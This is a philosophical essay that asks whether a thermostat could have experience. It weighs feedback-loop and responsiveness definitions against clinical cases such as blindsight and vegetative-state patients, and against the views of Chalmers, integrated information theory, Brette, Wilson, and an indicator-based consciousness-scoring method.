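Gordon Seidoh Worley, who has several essays in *Phenomenology*, the discussion site LessWrong's index of writing about the study of experience, proposed in a forum exchange about chatbots that the thing worth calling "consciousness" is a closed feedback loop. When another reader asked whether that included even thermostats, he said it did. He also accepted that a chatbot on its own would not qualify, because it forms no loop, although the chatbot and the person typing to it might qualify together. By the same reasoning, a thermostat qualifies only together with its furnace and house.

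A critic objected that Worley was only redefining the word "conscious". According to the critic, arguments like his follow a pattern: consciousness has some property P, so everything with P is conscious, at least "in a sense". For panpsychists, who hold that everything has some degree of consciousness, P is existence. Other people choose making models of the world, or communicating. The critic asked what Worley was claiming about thermostats by calling them conscious, beyond the fact that they contain feedback loops.

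Worley replied that the word was already vague, and that he was offering a more precise definition, which he thought captured the core of what people mean and fitted the world as we find it. He is right about the vagueness, which is also the starting point of *LLM chatbots have ~half of the kinds of "consciousness" that humans believe in*. *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)* also argues that an analysis can depart from what people now say and believe, yet still be about what they have meant all along. An assayer who tells a miner that the rock he calls gold is pyrite hasn't given "gold" a new meaning, because the miner always meant the metal used in coins and rings and was wrong about the rock.

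The comparison suggests a way to test Worley's reply, since a sharpened definition ought to fit the cases that everyone already agreed on. Someone in dreamless sleep is about as clear a case as there is of a person without experience, but feedback loops still regulate her breathing, blood sugar and temperature. Worley could say that the loops are conscious although she isn't, or that she is conscious to some small degree. Neither answer explains the difference between being asleep and being awake, which is largely what people use the word "consciousness" to mark. Closed-loop feedback is present in both states, so Worley's definition doesn't capture the core of the ordinary idea.

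Worley's earlier essays set a higher standard. He wrote that a steam engine with a governor, which lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast, "experiences itself" but is not yet phenomenally conscious. He then added a second governor to control the first. It stops the throttle from closing if the throttle has been open within the last second, and from opening if it has been closed within the last second. This gives the engine a sort of memory of its own throttle. Worley concluded that the engine now experiences itself experiencing itself, which he took to be enough for phenomenal consciousness.

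Many thermostats that control air conditioning contain something similar. After the compressor stops, a timer keeps it off for a few minutes, because restarting it too soon can damage it. By the standard of those essays, the timer may be what makes the thermostat conscious. This is hard to believe, and it seemed to follow only because Worley uses "experience" for any interaction between one piece of the world and another. In that sense the governor experiences the engine, and a second governor experiences the first, but we have no reason to think that these interactions feel like anything. Worley accepted that on his view even rocks are conscious to a negligible degree. He has since said that he mixed too much metaphysics into the essays, though he stands by their main idea.

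Worley has a better argument, based on size. He imagines a machine that copes with as many situations as a person does but has no model of the world, so it needs a separate mechanism for each one. With 10,000 words and ten words to a sentence, there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sentences. If each describes a different situation, and situations can combine in threes, the machine needs 10¹²⁰ mechanisms, which would not fit on Earth. He offers these figures partly as a joke, and most strings of ten words describe nothing. Still, it is plausible that nothing of a practical size could do what people do with a list of fixed reactions. This is a reason to think that any system as adaptable as a person must use the same information for many purposes. It isn't a reason to think that using information in this way is felt, and it doesn't apply to the thermostat, which copes with only one kind of situation.

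### Grades of responsiveness

Some responses depend on much more than others. A *fixed* reaction depends on one variable, as when a lamp comes on at dusk. A *contextual* reaction also depends on what else the system has registered, so the same reading can lead to different actions. When a system's use of information is *flexible*, what it registers can guide many different tasks, including some it has never done before.

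A basic thermostat turns on the heat when a room cools to 18 °C and cannot respond in any other way. One with a motion detector may leave the heat off at that temperature if nobody is home. A person in the same room can shut the window, fetch a sweater, warn a guest, wonder whether the boiler has failed, or decide that the cold will help her stay awake, and no one had to connect her sense of temperature to each of these responses separately.

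The basic thermostat belongs with the fixed reactions, though less clearly than the lamp does. Its response depends on the dial and, in an on/off model, slightly on the device's recent past. If the heat comes on at 19.5 °C and goes off at 20.5 °C, then at 20 °C it will be on if the room has been warming up and off if the room has been cooling down. The thermostat stores one bit of information about its previous state. This is context in a very limited sense, because the bit only affects whether the heating stays on.

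Scientific theories of consciousness also give feedback an important role, but they require a particular kind. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes two of them. According to recurrent processing theory, a visual perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. For example, the brain may use color to guess what an object is, then use that guess to refine its estimate of the color. Global workspace theory requires a much larger loop, in which specialized parts of the brain share their conclusions in a common workspace, which sends them back out to all the parts. Both loops run inside the brain, and the one in the visual example corrects the brain's own estimate. A thermostat's loop corrects only the air temperature, and the device cannot check its sensor's reading.

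In *The Mind as a City*, Reppel compares consciousness to a control system with several components, feedback loops and characteristic ways of failing. This may be a helpful description of a conscious brain, but it doesn't imply that control systems in general are conscious, just as describing the heart as a pump doesn't imply that all pumps are hearts.

Newen and Montemayor, in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025), sort experience, rather than responses, into grades. The most primitive is *basic arousal*, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic affective states without focused attention. *General alertness* adds the ability to attend to one signal among several, such as a sound rather than a sight, and to switch between them. Humans have this kind of consciousness in everyday life, and so do many other mammals. Newen and Montemayor treat awareness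 of one's own mental states as a special case of alertness.

Newen and Montemayor think that basic arousal evolved as an alarm. The body continuously makes slow adjustments to variables such as temperature and breathing, but sometimes one of them suddenly leaves the range that the body can tolerate. Pain then takes over the whole animal until it has dealt with the danger. Their evidence that this doesn't require the cortex, the brain's outer layer, includes experiments on cats that had had their entire cortex removed. The cats still moved purposefully, found their way by sight and touch, and learned to tell two visual signals apart in a T-shaped maze. In another experiment, researchers anesthetized macaques and electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The monkeys woke up and reacted to painful stimuli, but Newen and Montemayor think they were not alert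 enough for tasks that need focused attention. When the stimulation stopped, the monkeys returned to their anesthetized state.

General alertness corresponds fairly well to the flexible use of information. Basic arousal, however, has no counterpart among the grades of response, because it is a simple form of experience and not just a simple reaction. A thermostat most resembles the slow adjustments that the alarm interrupts. A manufacturer could add an alarm that overrode every other setting and ran the heater at full power whenever the room fell below 5 °C. The device would do something like the job that Newen and Montemayor assign to pain. But their theory is about what experience does for the animals that have it, so it doesn't imply that the device, or anything else, has experience just because it does the same job. They also say that an animal could in principle make a survival reaction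 without consciousness.

The evidence that the cats and macaques had experiences is that they were responsive, meaning that they moved purposefully and reacted to pain. Responsiveness is decent evidence in a mammal because similar reactions in humans usually come with feelings and depend on similar parts of the brain, but neither reason applies to a thermostat.

### Responding without reported awareness

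Newen and Montemayor point out that someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull her hand away before she feels the pain. The spinal cord can produce this withdrawal without the brain. If an injury cuts the cord completely, a pinprick to the foot may still make the leg pull back, although the person feels nothing there and may know the leg moved only by seeing it. A withdrawal reflex is a fixed reaction, so it is the closest thing in the human body to what the thermostat does.

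Some spinal responses are more complex. In 1853, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of decapitated frogs, and they wiped it off with the nearest foot. If he had removed that foot, a frog would make a few useless movements with the stump and then wipe off the acid with the other leg. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord is conscious. The philosopher Hermann Lotze replied that the cord might only be repeating habits the frog had acquired when it still had a brain. They agreed about what the frogs did, so more experiments of the same sort would not have settled the question. Anyone who defines consciousness as responsiveness can still accept Pflüger's conclusion, but they would also have to accept that a person with a severed spinal cord has a second consciousness in her lower back that she can't know anything about.

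Blindsight raises the question of whether the human brain can respond to something without being conscious of it. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked such a patient, known as D.B., to guess where a light had appeared in the blind area, or whether a line there was vertical or horizontal. D.B. was right far more often than chance would predict, and was astonished to hear it. *Intact Navigation Skills after Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex* (2008), by Beatrice de Gelder, Marco Tamietto and colleagues, describes a man known as T.N. who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes. When the researchers asked him to walk down a corridor without his cane, he walked around all the boxes and chairs that they had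 put in the way without telling him.

Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that these patients have faint, abnormal visual experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. This would explain the results, because a weak signal can make a patient look sighted in one test and almost blind in another. Suppose the patient's evidence for a light varies randomly from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 when there is no light and 1.2 when there is one. If he has to say which of two moments contained the light, and picks the one with more evidence, he will be right about 80% of the time. If he instead has to say whether he saw anything, and says yes only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, he will say yes on about 10% of the trials with a light and on fewer than 1% of those without.

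The calculation shows that patients' accurate guesses and denials of seeing anything aren't enough to prove unconscious vision. It also doesn't show that the patients have any visual experience, since a signal can be weak without being felt. D.B. sometimes reported a vague feeling that something was there, which supports Phillips's view, but researchers still disagree about what D.B. meant.

Even if at least some blindsight is unconscious, a defender of the responsiveness view can reply that the patients' responses are limited. They usually have to be prompted to guess, and they don't spontaneously use what is in the blind area to plan or to start a conversation. If consciousness is *flexible* responsiveness, neither blindsight nor reflexes are counterexamples. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, imagined a patient who had learned to prompt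 himself, so that he found himself knowing that there was an X on his left while insisting that he saw nothing. Nobody has found such a patient, but people who think he would be missing something are distinguishing experience from even quite flexible use of information.

Sleepwalkers are more capable than D.B. in some ways. They open doors, go downstairs and occasionally cook or drive. They often remember none of it in the morning, but they may still have experienced it at the time. When Delphine Oudiette and colleagues (2009) interviewed adult patients for *Dreamlike Mentations during Sleepwalking and Sleep Terrors in Adults*, about seven in ten recalled something like a dream from at least one episode. A man who drags his wife out of bed because he believes the ceiling is falling may be vividly experiencing a situation that doesn't exist. Sleepwalking is therefore weaker evidence for unconscious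 action than people often suppose.

In "highway hypnosis", a driver arrives at a familiar destination with no memory of the trip. Reppel lists this, along with a jazz musician's improvising, among the things people do without consciousness. But the driver may well have been conscious of every red light and forgotten each one within seconds. Spinal reflexes make a better case against equating responsiveness with experience. A person with a spinal injury can still have reflexes in her foot when signals from it never reach her brain, and her lack of feeling there can't be put down to forgetting.

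### Awareness without an outward response

Dreams are the most familiar case of experience without responsiveness to one's surroundings. A woman who dreams that she is running from a dog lies almost still, because the brain suppresses most muscle activity during the stage of sleep in which vivid dreams are most common. Some people know when they are dreaming and can signal by moving their eyes. In *Real-Time Dialogue between Experimenters and Dreamers during REM Sleep*, Karen Konkoly and colleagues (2021) asked sleepers questions such as "What is 8 minus 6?" and got correct answers on 18% of 158 attempts. Most attempts got no answer. Ordinary dreamers don't answer either, but anyone who has woken from a nightmare knows that it was an experience. The defender can say that the woman is responding to the dog. But her own brain has made up that situation, and an observer at the bedside can't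 check whether she is responding to it.

A stroke in the brainstem can cause locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person awake and thinking clearly but unable to move anything except the eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a magazine editor with the syndrome, wrote a memoir by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. Because he could still blink, his case doesn't show consciousness without any response, but it does show how little a conscious person may be able to respond. If he had lost the ability to blink too, nobody would think his experience had ended then.

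During surgery, patients often receive a drug that paralyzes the muscles. An anesthetist can keep the drug out of one hand by first inflating a cuff around the forearm, and then ask the patient to squeeze with that hand. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders et al., 2017) reports that 12 of 260 patients tested this way squeezed soon after a breathing tube was inserted. The cuff affects whether patients can respond but is very unlikely to affect whether they are conscious, so presumably some patients without a cuff are aware of what is happening and cannot show it.

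Brain scans have revealed similar cases among people with severe brain injuries. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman five months after a traffic accident. She was in a vegetative state, meaning that she had periods of wakefulness but showed no behavior that suggested awareness. The researchers scanned her brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. During the scan, they asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others, with periods of rest for comparison.

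When she was asked to imagine tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. The instruction to imagine her house produced activity in different regions, including one that healthy people use to recognize places. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of 12 healthy volunteers who followed the same instructions.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have set off this activity automatically, without her deciding to do anything. Owen's team replied that it lasted for about 30 seconds at a time, until they told her to rest, which is much longer than the effect of just hearing a word. Later work made the automatic explanation harder to maintain. *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (Martin Monti, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010) reported that 5 of 54 patients could change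 their brain activity on request. The researchers asked one of these patients to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no", and then asked him six questions about his family. He answered five correctly. Since the questions did not contain the words "tennis" or "house", he had to work out which one to imagine.

A much larger study, Yelena Bodien and colleagues' *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), combined results for 353 adults from six centers. The researchers tested the patients' behavior at the bedside and also gave them instructions during fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow any instruction, 60 (25%) followed one on fMRI or EEG. Of the 112 who did visibly follow instructions, only 43 (38%) also did so on fMRI or EEG.

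The 25% is not a reliable estimate for all unresponsive patients, because the centers chose their own patients and used different methods. The 38% is just as important for the responsiveness view, because most of the patients who could certainly follow instructions failed the more sophisticated test. A doctor can therefore conclude very little from a failure. A patient may fall asleep in the scanner, fail to understand the words, or have an injury that has taken away her motivation to take part. Bodien, quoted by Mass General Brigham, one of the hospital groups involved, asks how to use this "unseen cognitive capacity" to communicate with patients. According to the University of Cambridge, the team also wants easier methods than fMRI and EEG.

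There is some evidence that a positive result also predicts better recovery. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Jan Claassen and colleagues (2019) used EEG to test 104 patients soon after their injuries, and 16 showed signs of following instructions to move a hand. A year later, 44% of those 16 could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others.

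A defender of the responsiveness view can fairly reply that imagining tennis on request is a response, even though it takes place inside the brain. The woman whom Owen studied had to understand a sentence, do what it asked, keep doing it and then stop. Owen found that she was aware by asking her to do something and checking whether she did it, so his method depends on treating responsiveness as evidence of consciousness. His study refutes the idea that consciousness consists of visible behavior, but not the idea that it is a *capacity* to register what is happening and respond to it, whether or not the muscles work.

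This reply makes the view more believable, but the view loses some of its original appeal because a lifeguard on a beach can't check for this kind of response. The defender also has to say which events inside a brain count as responses. The brain of someone in dreamless sleep reacts electrically to a noise in the street, and if that counted, she would be conscious of the noise. The natural solution is to count only brain responses that can guide many different actions, as the woman's understanding of the instructions presumably could have if her body had worked. Even then, the definition leaves out a possible patient who is in pain but too badly injured to understand a request or form a plan. Newen and Montemayor would say that she has basic arousal without alertness. It is not obvious that her being in pain depends on whether the pain can guide many different actions.

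With this restriction, the responsiveness view no longer includes the thermostat. An unresponsive patient may have abilities that nobody can see from the bedside, but a basic thermostat has no hidden abilities, only a sensor, a comparison and a switch. If it has experience, that can't be because of how much it can do. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, David Chalmers calls it "faint-hearted" to stop at a simple neural network, but he has to argue for going further on other grounds.

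## Whether a thermostat could have experience

Chalmers goes further, for reasons that have little to do with how much a thermostat can do. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he responds to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who offered a small artificial neural network as a model of consciousness. Like the network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, though it has fewer parts. Lloyd emphasized that a network can hold several pieces of information in the same units at once, much as someone looking at a cottage takes in many aspects of it together. Chalmers replies that the simplest experience might lack this richness. He imagines a creature so damaged that the only distinction it can still feel is between hot and cold. It would still have experiences, and a thermostat makes the same distinction.

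### What remains when the stricter tests go

Chalmers next asks what a system must be able to do to have experience. Reporting can't be required, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they cannot report. Introspection also seems unnecessary. People experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience, and a dog might see without being able to think about its own seeing. Chalmers points out that complexity, which some people suggest as the requirement, matters only for what it makes possible. Living things are complex because adaptation and reproduction require it. If experience also requires complexity, the complexity must support some further ability, which nobody has managed to identify.

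Chalmers looks at a process that produces experience in people, such as color vision. Its essential features seem to be that it tells things apart and makes the result available to the overall system for controlling behavior. A thermostat tells warm from cold and uses the result to control the heat. He concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat.

However, the phrase "available to the overall system" covers very different things. In a dog, what it sees can affect where it runs, what it remembers and whether it barks. In a thermostat, the overall system is little more than a switch. Dogs show that experience doesn't require reports, and perhaps not introspection either. But dogs have many other capacities that thermostats lack, so they don't show that experience is possible in a system that lacks all of them.

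In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers suggests that something like a thermostat might have very simple experience, and he argues for this by considering progressively simpler animals. A mouse makes many perceptual distinctions, and it is natural to suppose that it feels a difference for each. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer. If experience disappeared while perception was still fairly complex, either it would vanish all at once, or some animals would perceive a lot and experience hardly any of it. Chalmers thinks it at least as plausible that experience becomes simpler as perception does, so that the simplest perceivers, such as thermostats, would have the simplest experience. He says this is a reasonable possibility that he has not proved.

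Chalmers also finds it odd that a system with some number of parts should have no experience while a system with one more part has some. No exact number of hairs separates bald from not bald because "bald" is a vague word, but he doubts that whether something has experience could be vague in the same way. Any particular threshold would look arbitrary. Yet nature does have thresholds. Water freezes at 0 °C, and warm water is not slightly frozen. Physicists can explain freezing by what the molecules do, but Chalmers thinks no such explanation is available for experience, so a threshold would have to be part of a basic law of nature. A law without a threshold would be simpler, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it, but a weak one while nobody has written down either law.

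Chalmers is more convincing when he examines why a conscious thermostat sounds crazy. People look inside the device and find no room for experience, but they wouldn't find any in a brain either, even if they understood every cell. They may also be thinking of intelligence, thought or a sense of self, all of which he says thermostats lack. He has in mind an unarticulated "flash" of experience, without concepts.

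When John Searle reviewed David Chalmers's book, he described Chalmers as committed to panpsychism. Chalmers answered in a letter to the New York Review of Books, *Response to Searle* (1997), that he had only explored the view and remained agnostic. Searle had also objected that thermostats lack the structure that consciousness requires. Chalmers replied that this was the point at issue, and that anyone who knew what structure was required would have solved half of the mind-body problem. This reply is fair, but it weakens his own case as well as Searle's, because if nobody knows what structure is required, nobody knows whether a thermostat has it.

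Chalmers also denies that a thermostat or any similar model explains experience. Lloyd had conceded that his network felt nothing and was only a model of consciousness. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that the network is conscious than that it is a model of consciousness, because a model is supposed to explain something. These models explain how a system can make distinctions and act on them, but not why doing so should feel like anything. A bigger network would not explain this either. If thermostats had experience, it would be as puzzling as ours.

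### Information with two aspects

Chalmers thinks that no account of processing can explain experience by itself, so he looks for a law connecting the two and suggests that it might involve information. He borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is a difference that makes a difference. A light switch can rest at any number of angles, but it counts as having only two states because its position only determines whether the lamp is on or off. Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. If they are equally likely, being in one carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. He supposes that there might be three corresponding experiences, different from one another but with no further structure. They would be simpler even than seeing black, white and gray.

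On this view, the on/off thermostat described earlier, with its dial at 20 °C, is in the same information state at 12 °C as at 17 °C, because it does the same thing at both temperatures. If it had experiences, the two temperatures would feel the same to it. The proportional heater gives 1,600 W at 12 °C and 600 W at 17 °C at the same setting, so these temperatures put it in different states. But it also gives 1,600 W at 7 °C if someone turns the dial down to 15 °C. The states that affect its heating therefore correspond to the gap between the reading and the setting, not to the temperature.

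Experiences have a structure of similarities and differences. Colors, for instance, vary along three dimensions. Because people can compare and match colors, something in the brain must also vary along three dimensions and affect what they do. Chalmers proposes that the two structures match because information has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. On this view, every experience corresponds to an information state that the brain physically realizes, and at least some kinds of physically realized information have a corresponding experience. Whether a thermostat has experiences depends on whether the information it realizes is one of those kinds.

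Chalmers's main argument for the proposal concerns what people say about their experience. When someone sees red, the parts of her brain that produce speech have access only to the color's position among the possible colors, not to wavelengths of light or the firing of her neurons. If a friend asks her how red differs from green, she can say little more than that they look different. A system built like this would naturally come to believe that it had qualities it couldn't describe. Chalmers reasons that if information states explain why we judge that we have experiences, they may also be the basis of those experiences. This is a good reason to connect information with experience in creatures that make such judgments, but it gives us no reason to extend the connection to a thermostat, which makes none.

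Without a limit, the proposal implies that experience is nearly everywhere, because there is information wherever there is causation, even in a rock expanding in the sun. Chalmers would say that the rock contains systems with experiences but does not have experiences itself, whereas a thermostat has one obvious set of information states, because we pick it out as an information processor. But people decided what the thermostat was for and which of its states mattered, and it would be strange if their decision determined whether it had experiences. On this proposal, one brain may also contain many subjects of experience, perhaps including single neurons, an idea Chalmers finds more counterintuitive than a conscious thermostat.

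He therefore considers possible limits. One is that only amplified information is experienced. A thermostat would easily meet this condition, since a slight warming of its sensor shuts down a furnace. Another is that experience requires active change, so a thermostat might experience nothing while the room stayed at a steady temperature. He also considers whether simple systems might have only some ingredient of experience, which adds up to experience in more complicated ones. He doesn't claim to know which limit is right, or whether thermostats would fall within it.

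### Cutting the system in two

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, sets a definite limit on which systems could have experience. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have and derives what a physical system would need to have them too. For example, according to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), every experience is unitary, so whatever produces it must have causal powers as a whole system.

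*Qualia*, an earlier paper on the theory, compares a person with a photodiode, a simple light detector, in front of a screen that switches between light and dark. The photodiode distinguishes two possibilities, which gives it one bit of information. A person who sees the light rules out darkness, a blue screen, a checkerboard and every frame of every film. But the amount of information can't be the only difference. A camera with a million photodiodes registers a million bits, but each photodiode works independently, so cutting the sensor in half would not change what either half registered.

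The quantity phi is meant to measure what such a cut would destroy. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) defined it in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* as the information that a whole system generates beyond what its parts do independently. Later versions added that influence must run both ways. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* explains this with a company's board of directors. An employee who transcribes recordings of the board's meetings is affected by the board, but he is not an integral part of it if he can't influence it in return.

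A pair of elements, A and B, shows how the rule works. Each is either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's last state. Their present states therefore predict both of their next states, which is two bits of information. Cutting the link from A to B, by replacing its signal with random noise, makes B's next state random and loses one of the two bits. Cutting the link from B to A also loses one bit. Now suppose that B still copies A, but A gets its state from outside the pair. Cutting from A to B still loses a bit, but cutting from B to A loses nothing, because there is no signal to replace. The theory scores a system by its least damaging cut, so the first pair scores one bit and the second scores zero. The theory's actual formula is more elaborate, but it also gives the second pair zero. In a published example with six elements, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of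 Consciousness* assigns zero to every set that includes an element without two-way connections to the rest.

In a basic thermostat, the sensor affects the comparison and the comparison affects the switch, but there is no influence in the other direction, so its phi under integrated information theory is zero. An on/off model with separate temperatures for switching on and off might score higher if the state of its switch also affects the comparison. Under the theory, those two parts might well have a trace of experience. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* accepts this kind of result and describes a photodiode made of a detector and a predictor as "minimally conscious".

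The basic thermostat also belongs to a larger loop that runs through the furnace and the house. However this loop is divided in two, each part affects the other, so its integrated information need not be zero. An assessment of the thermostat alone treats the furnace and the air as background conditions, but the theory also requires an assessment of every larger set that includes them. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the most integrated information has experience. The loop would therefore need more than every other set that shares a part with it, including any circuit inside the furnace with two-way connections. The switch affects the air slowly, and drafts and sunlight interfere, so the loop doesn't look like a strong candidate. If it did have the most, the experience would belong to the heated house and not to the thermostat.

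Nobody has done this calculation for a real thermostat. In *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) say that phi is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The result depends on how the system is divided into parts, how long each time step lasts and what counts as a state of each part. Under the theory, researchers should use the choices that give the most integrated information, but a physical object allows an enormous number of them. The zero for a thermostat therefore applies to its wiring diagram. The physical device is also made of metal and plastic, whose atoms affect one another in both directions. Barrett and colleagues accept that the theory implies that space is filled with substrates of at least "proto" consciousness, and some of those could be in the thermostat even if it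 has no experience as a temperature controller.

The best evidence for the theory comes from brains. A magnetic pulse to the brain produces a varied, widespread electrical response in a conscious person, but a more uniform and local one in someone who is in deep sleep or under anesthesia. Barrett and colleagues consider this encouraging but note that the evidence fits weaker versions of the theory just as well, and arguably some of its rivals. A weaker version might say only that integration accompanies consciousness in human brains, which would imply nothing about thermostats.

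It would also be hard to get evidence from a thermostat's behavior. Hanson and Walker (2019) point out in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that integrated information theory makes physical feedback necessary for consciousness. A device without internal feedback could do the same job as one that has it, but under the theory only the second could have experience. On this view, responsiveness is not the same thing as consciousness, and it is not a reliable sign of consciousness in unfamiliar machines.

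### Whose information it is

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that Chalmers and Tononi both start by wrongly treating brains and thermostats as information processors of different sizes. He has also complained that integrated information theory has no sensible account of what makes something a subject. If part of a conscious brain could also be conscious, one person's head would contain an infinite number of minds. This is a serious problem for an unlimited version of Chalmers's proposal. Integrated information theory's rule that only the highest-scoring of several overlapping sets has experience is meant to solve the problem. But the rule oddly implies that a small circuit with a trace of experience could lose it just by becoming part of a more integrated machine, even if the circuit went on working exactly as before.

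Brette's other objection is that a thermostat cannot be conscious *of temperature*. The rest of the device would work the same way with a different sensor, as Dennett also noticed, so only someone who can see both the device and the room can connect its states with temperature. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the thermostat experiences something else. One of Brette's readers pointed out that an electric current applied to the visual cortex makes a person see a flash of light. The flash is a real experience even though there is no light in the room. Similarly, Chalmers had defined information states by their effects alone, so they do not have to be about anything.

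Brette also argues from the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch temporarily freezes everyone else by twitching her nose. He thinks it is clear that nobody experiences anything while frozen, and infers that something in a fixed state, such as "hot" or "cold", can't experience anything either. But a thermostat in a steady room would still respond at once if someone opened a window, whereas the frozen people would not respond to anything. This difference matters in integrated information theory, which allows a system whose elements are all inactive to have experience if they remain ready to respond. Brette's claim that experience as we know it involves change over time is more convincing, though he leaves open whether the thermostat and the room together might have experience.

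He then imagines a tiny scientist inside the device who sees only its signal. In an ordinary thermostat, "cold" always turns on the heat, so the signal and the action always occur together. The scientist could observe only one thing switching on and off, and without a memory she couldn't notice a rhythm. If she could decide when to turn on the heat, she would discover that heating changes the signal after a delay, and that the signal takes longer to change back if she has heated for longer. She would have worked out something like the concept of temperature. An ordinary thermostat cannot learn this because it cannot try a different action and observe the result.

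### A device stuck to the wall

In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* (2018), the philosopher Catherine Wilson takes up Chalmers's challenge to explain why a conscious thermostat is a crazy idea. She thinks that consciousness is an adaptation of animals, which move around, protect themselves and have to decide what to do. Some of their tasks are hard to automate, such as attending to an unexpected event, dealing with others of their species or rehearsing an action, and she suggests that consciousness does these more efficiently than unconscious machinery could. A person with blindsight can put a letter into a horizontal or a vertical mailbox slot, but does not know what to do when faced with both. Wilson takes this as a sign that animals sometimes need consciousness to decide.

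A thermostat has no use for experience, because it doesn't move, make decisions, or compete to pass on its genes. As Wilson puts it, the thermostat "is stuck to the wall". She says that if she were no more flexible than a thermostat, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. Similarly, she considers corals unlikely to feel pain because they can't get away from whatever is harming them.

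The ability to move can't be what matters most, since nobody would think a thermostat more likely to be conscious if it were attached to a robot vacuum cleaner. Wilson argues more convincingly that if consciousness exists because it helps animals, nothing would explain its presence in something it cannot help. This is a good argument against the view that thermostats acquired consciousness by luck. It is less effective against Chalmers, who suspects that experience may be a basic feature of the world, because basic features don't need to be useful. Wilson herself mentions that weight helps animals by keeping them from floating away, but that natural selection did not create weight and only adjusted how much of it an elephant or a mouse has. Someone who thinks that experience is everywhere can likewise say that natural selection adjusted the experience of animals without creating experience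 itself.

Wilson considers a similar objection about light. Fireflies evolved the ability to glow, but stars glow too, and people make light bulbs. She accepts that evolution might likewise have found a use for experience that already existed, and that people may one day build conscious devices by copying the relevant features of animals, such as sense organs and a unified nervous system. But she sees no reason to look for experience in thermostats or electrons. When panpsychists speak of "very simple" experience, she says, they are not entitled to imagine what a worm might feel, and without something like that to imagine, the phrase means very little. Chalmers more or less concedes this when he says that we couldn't imagine a thermostat's experiences. Wilson's argument shows that people claim very little when they say a thermostat feels something, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

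### Two indicators out of 37

Another approach combines the rival theories to estimate how likely a given system is to be conscious. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, developed such a method for assessing AI systems and also tried it on a thermostat. They sort theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether a theory bases consciousness on a system's behavior, its computations, its physical causal structure, the way it maintains itself as an organism, or its engagement with its surroundings. Each level has its own list of indicators, 37 in all. Chandaria and colleagues charitably granted the thermostat two of these, appropriately scaled responses and homeostatic regulation "of some kind", and the overall result was 0.000.

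To get this figure, the model first estimates the probability that the thermostat has what the theories at each level require. Each indicator raises the odds at its level if present and lowers them if absent. Chandaria and colleagues adapted the size of these effects from an earlier model, as a first approximation. For illustration, each present indicator could multiply the odds by four and each absent one divide them by four. At the organism level, the thermostat has one indicator out of six, so its odds would be multiplied by four once and divided by four five times, making them 256 times lower.

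The levels also affect one another. A system that meets the requirements at one level has a 0.8 chance of meeting those at the next, less detailed level, and a system that doesn't has a 0.2 chance. The thermostat almost certainly fails at the levels on both sides of the organism level. Each failure makes the odds at the organism level four times lower, so they are 1 to 16 before counting that level's own indicators and 1 to 4,096 after, a probability of about 0.0002. The probability is even lower at the other four levels.

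The last step is to average the five probabilities, weighting each level by how likely one thinks it is to be the one that matters for consciousness. With a weight of 0.2 on each level, the average in this example is about 0.00005, or 0.000 to three decimal places. Chandaria and colleagues also tried weights of 0.4 on each of the first two levels, and then on each of the last two, and still got 0.000 for the thermostat. This is expected, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it. The average for a fly, based on indicators they made up for illustration, rose from 0.841 to 0.976 between the same two sets of weights.

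Chandaria and colleagues included the thermostat, which scored 0.000, and a healthy human adult, who scored 1.000, to check the "face validity" of their method. They chose these cases because they already regarded the answers as clear, and a high score for the thermostat would have counted against the method. The thermostat's score therefore shouldn't be treated as new evidence that thermostats lack experience.

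The choice of indicators matters too. Integrated information theory belongs to the level concerned with physical causal structure. The seven indicators at that level include a model of the world, a model of oneself and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, none of which the theory requires. The "minimally conscious" photodiode would presumably lack at least five of the seven, so the method would count heavily against a device that has experience according to the theory. The method also conflicts with Chalmers's suggestion that simple discrimination might be enough, because a thermostat would still lose points for the other indicators it lacks.

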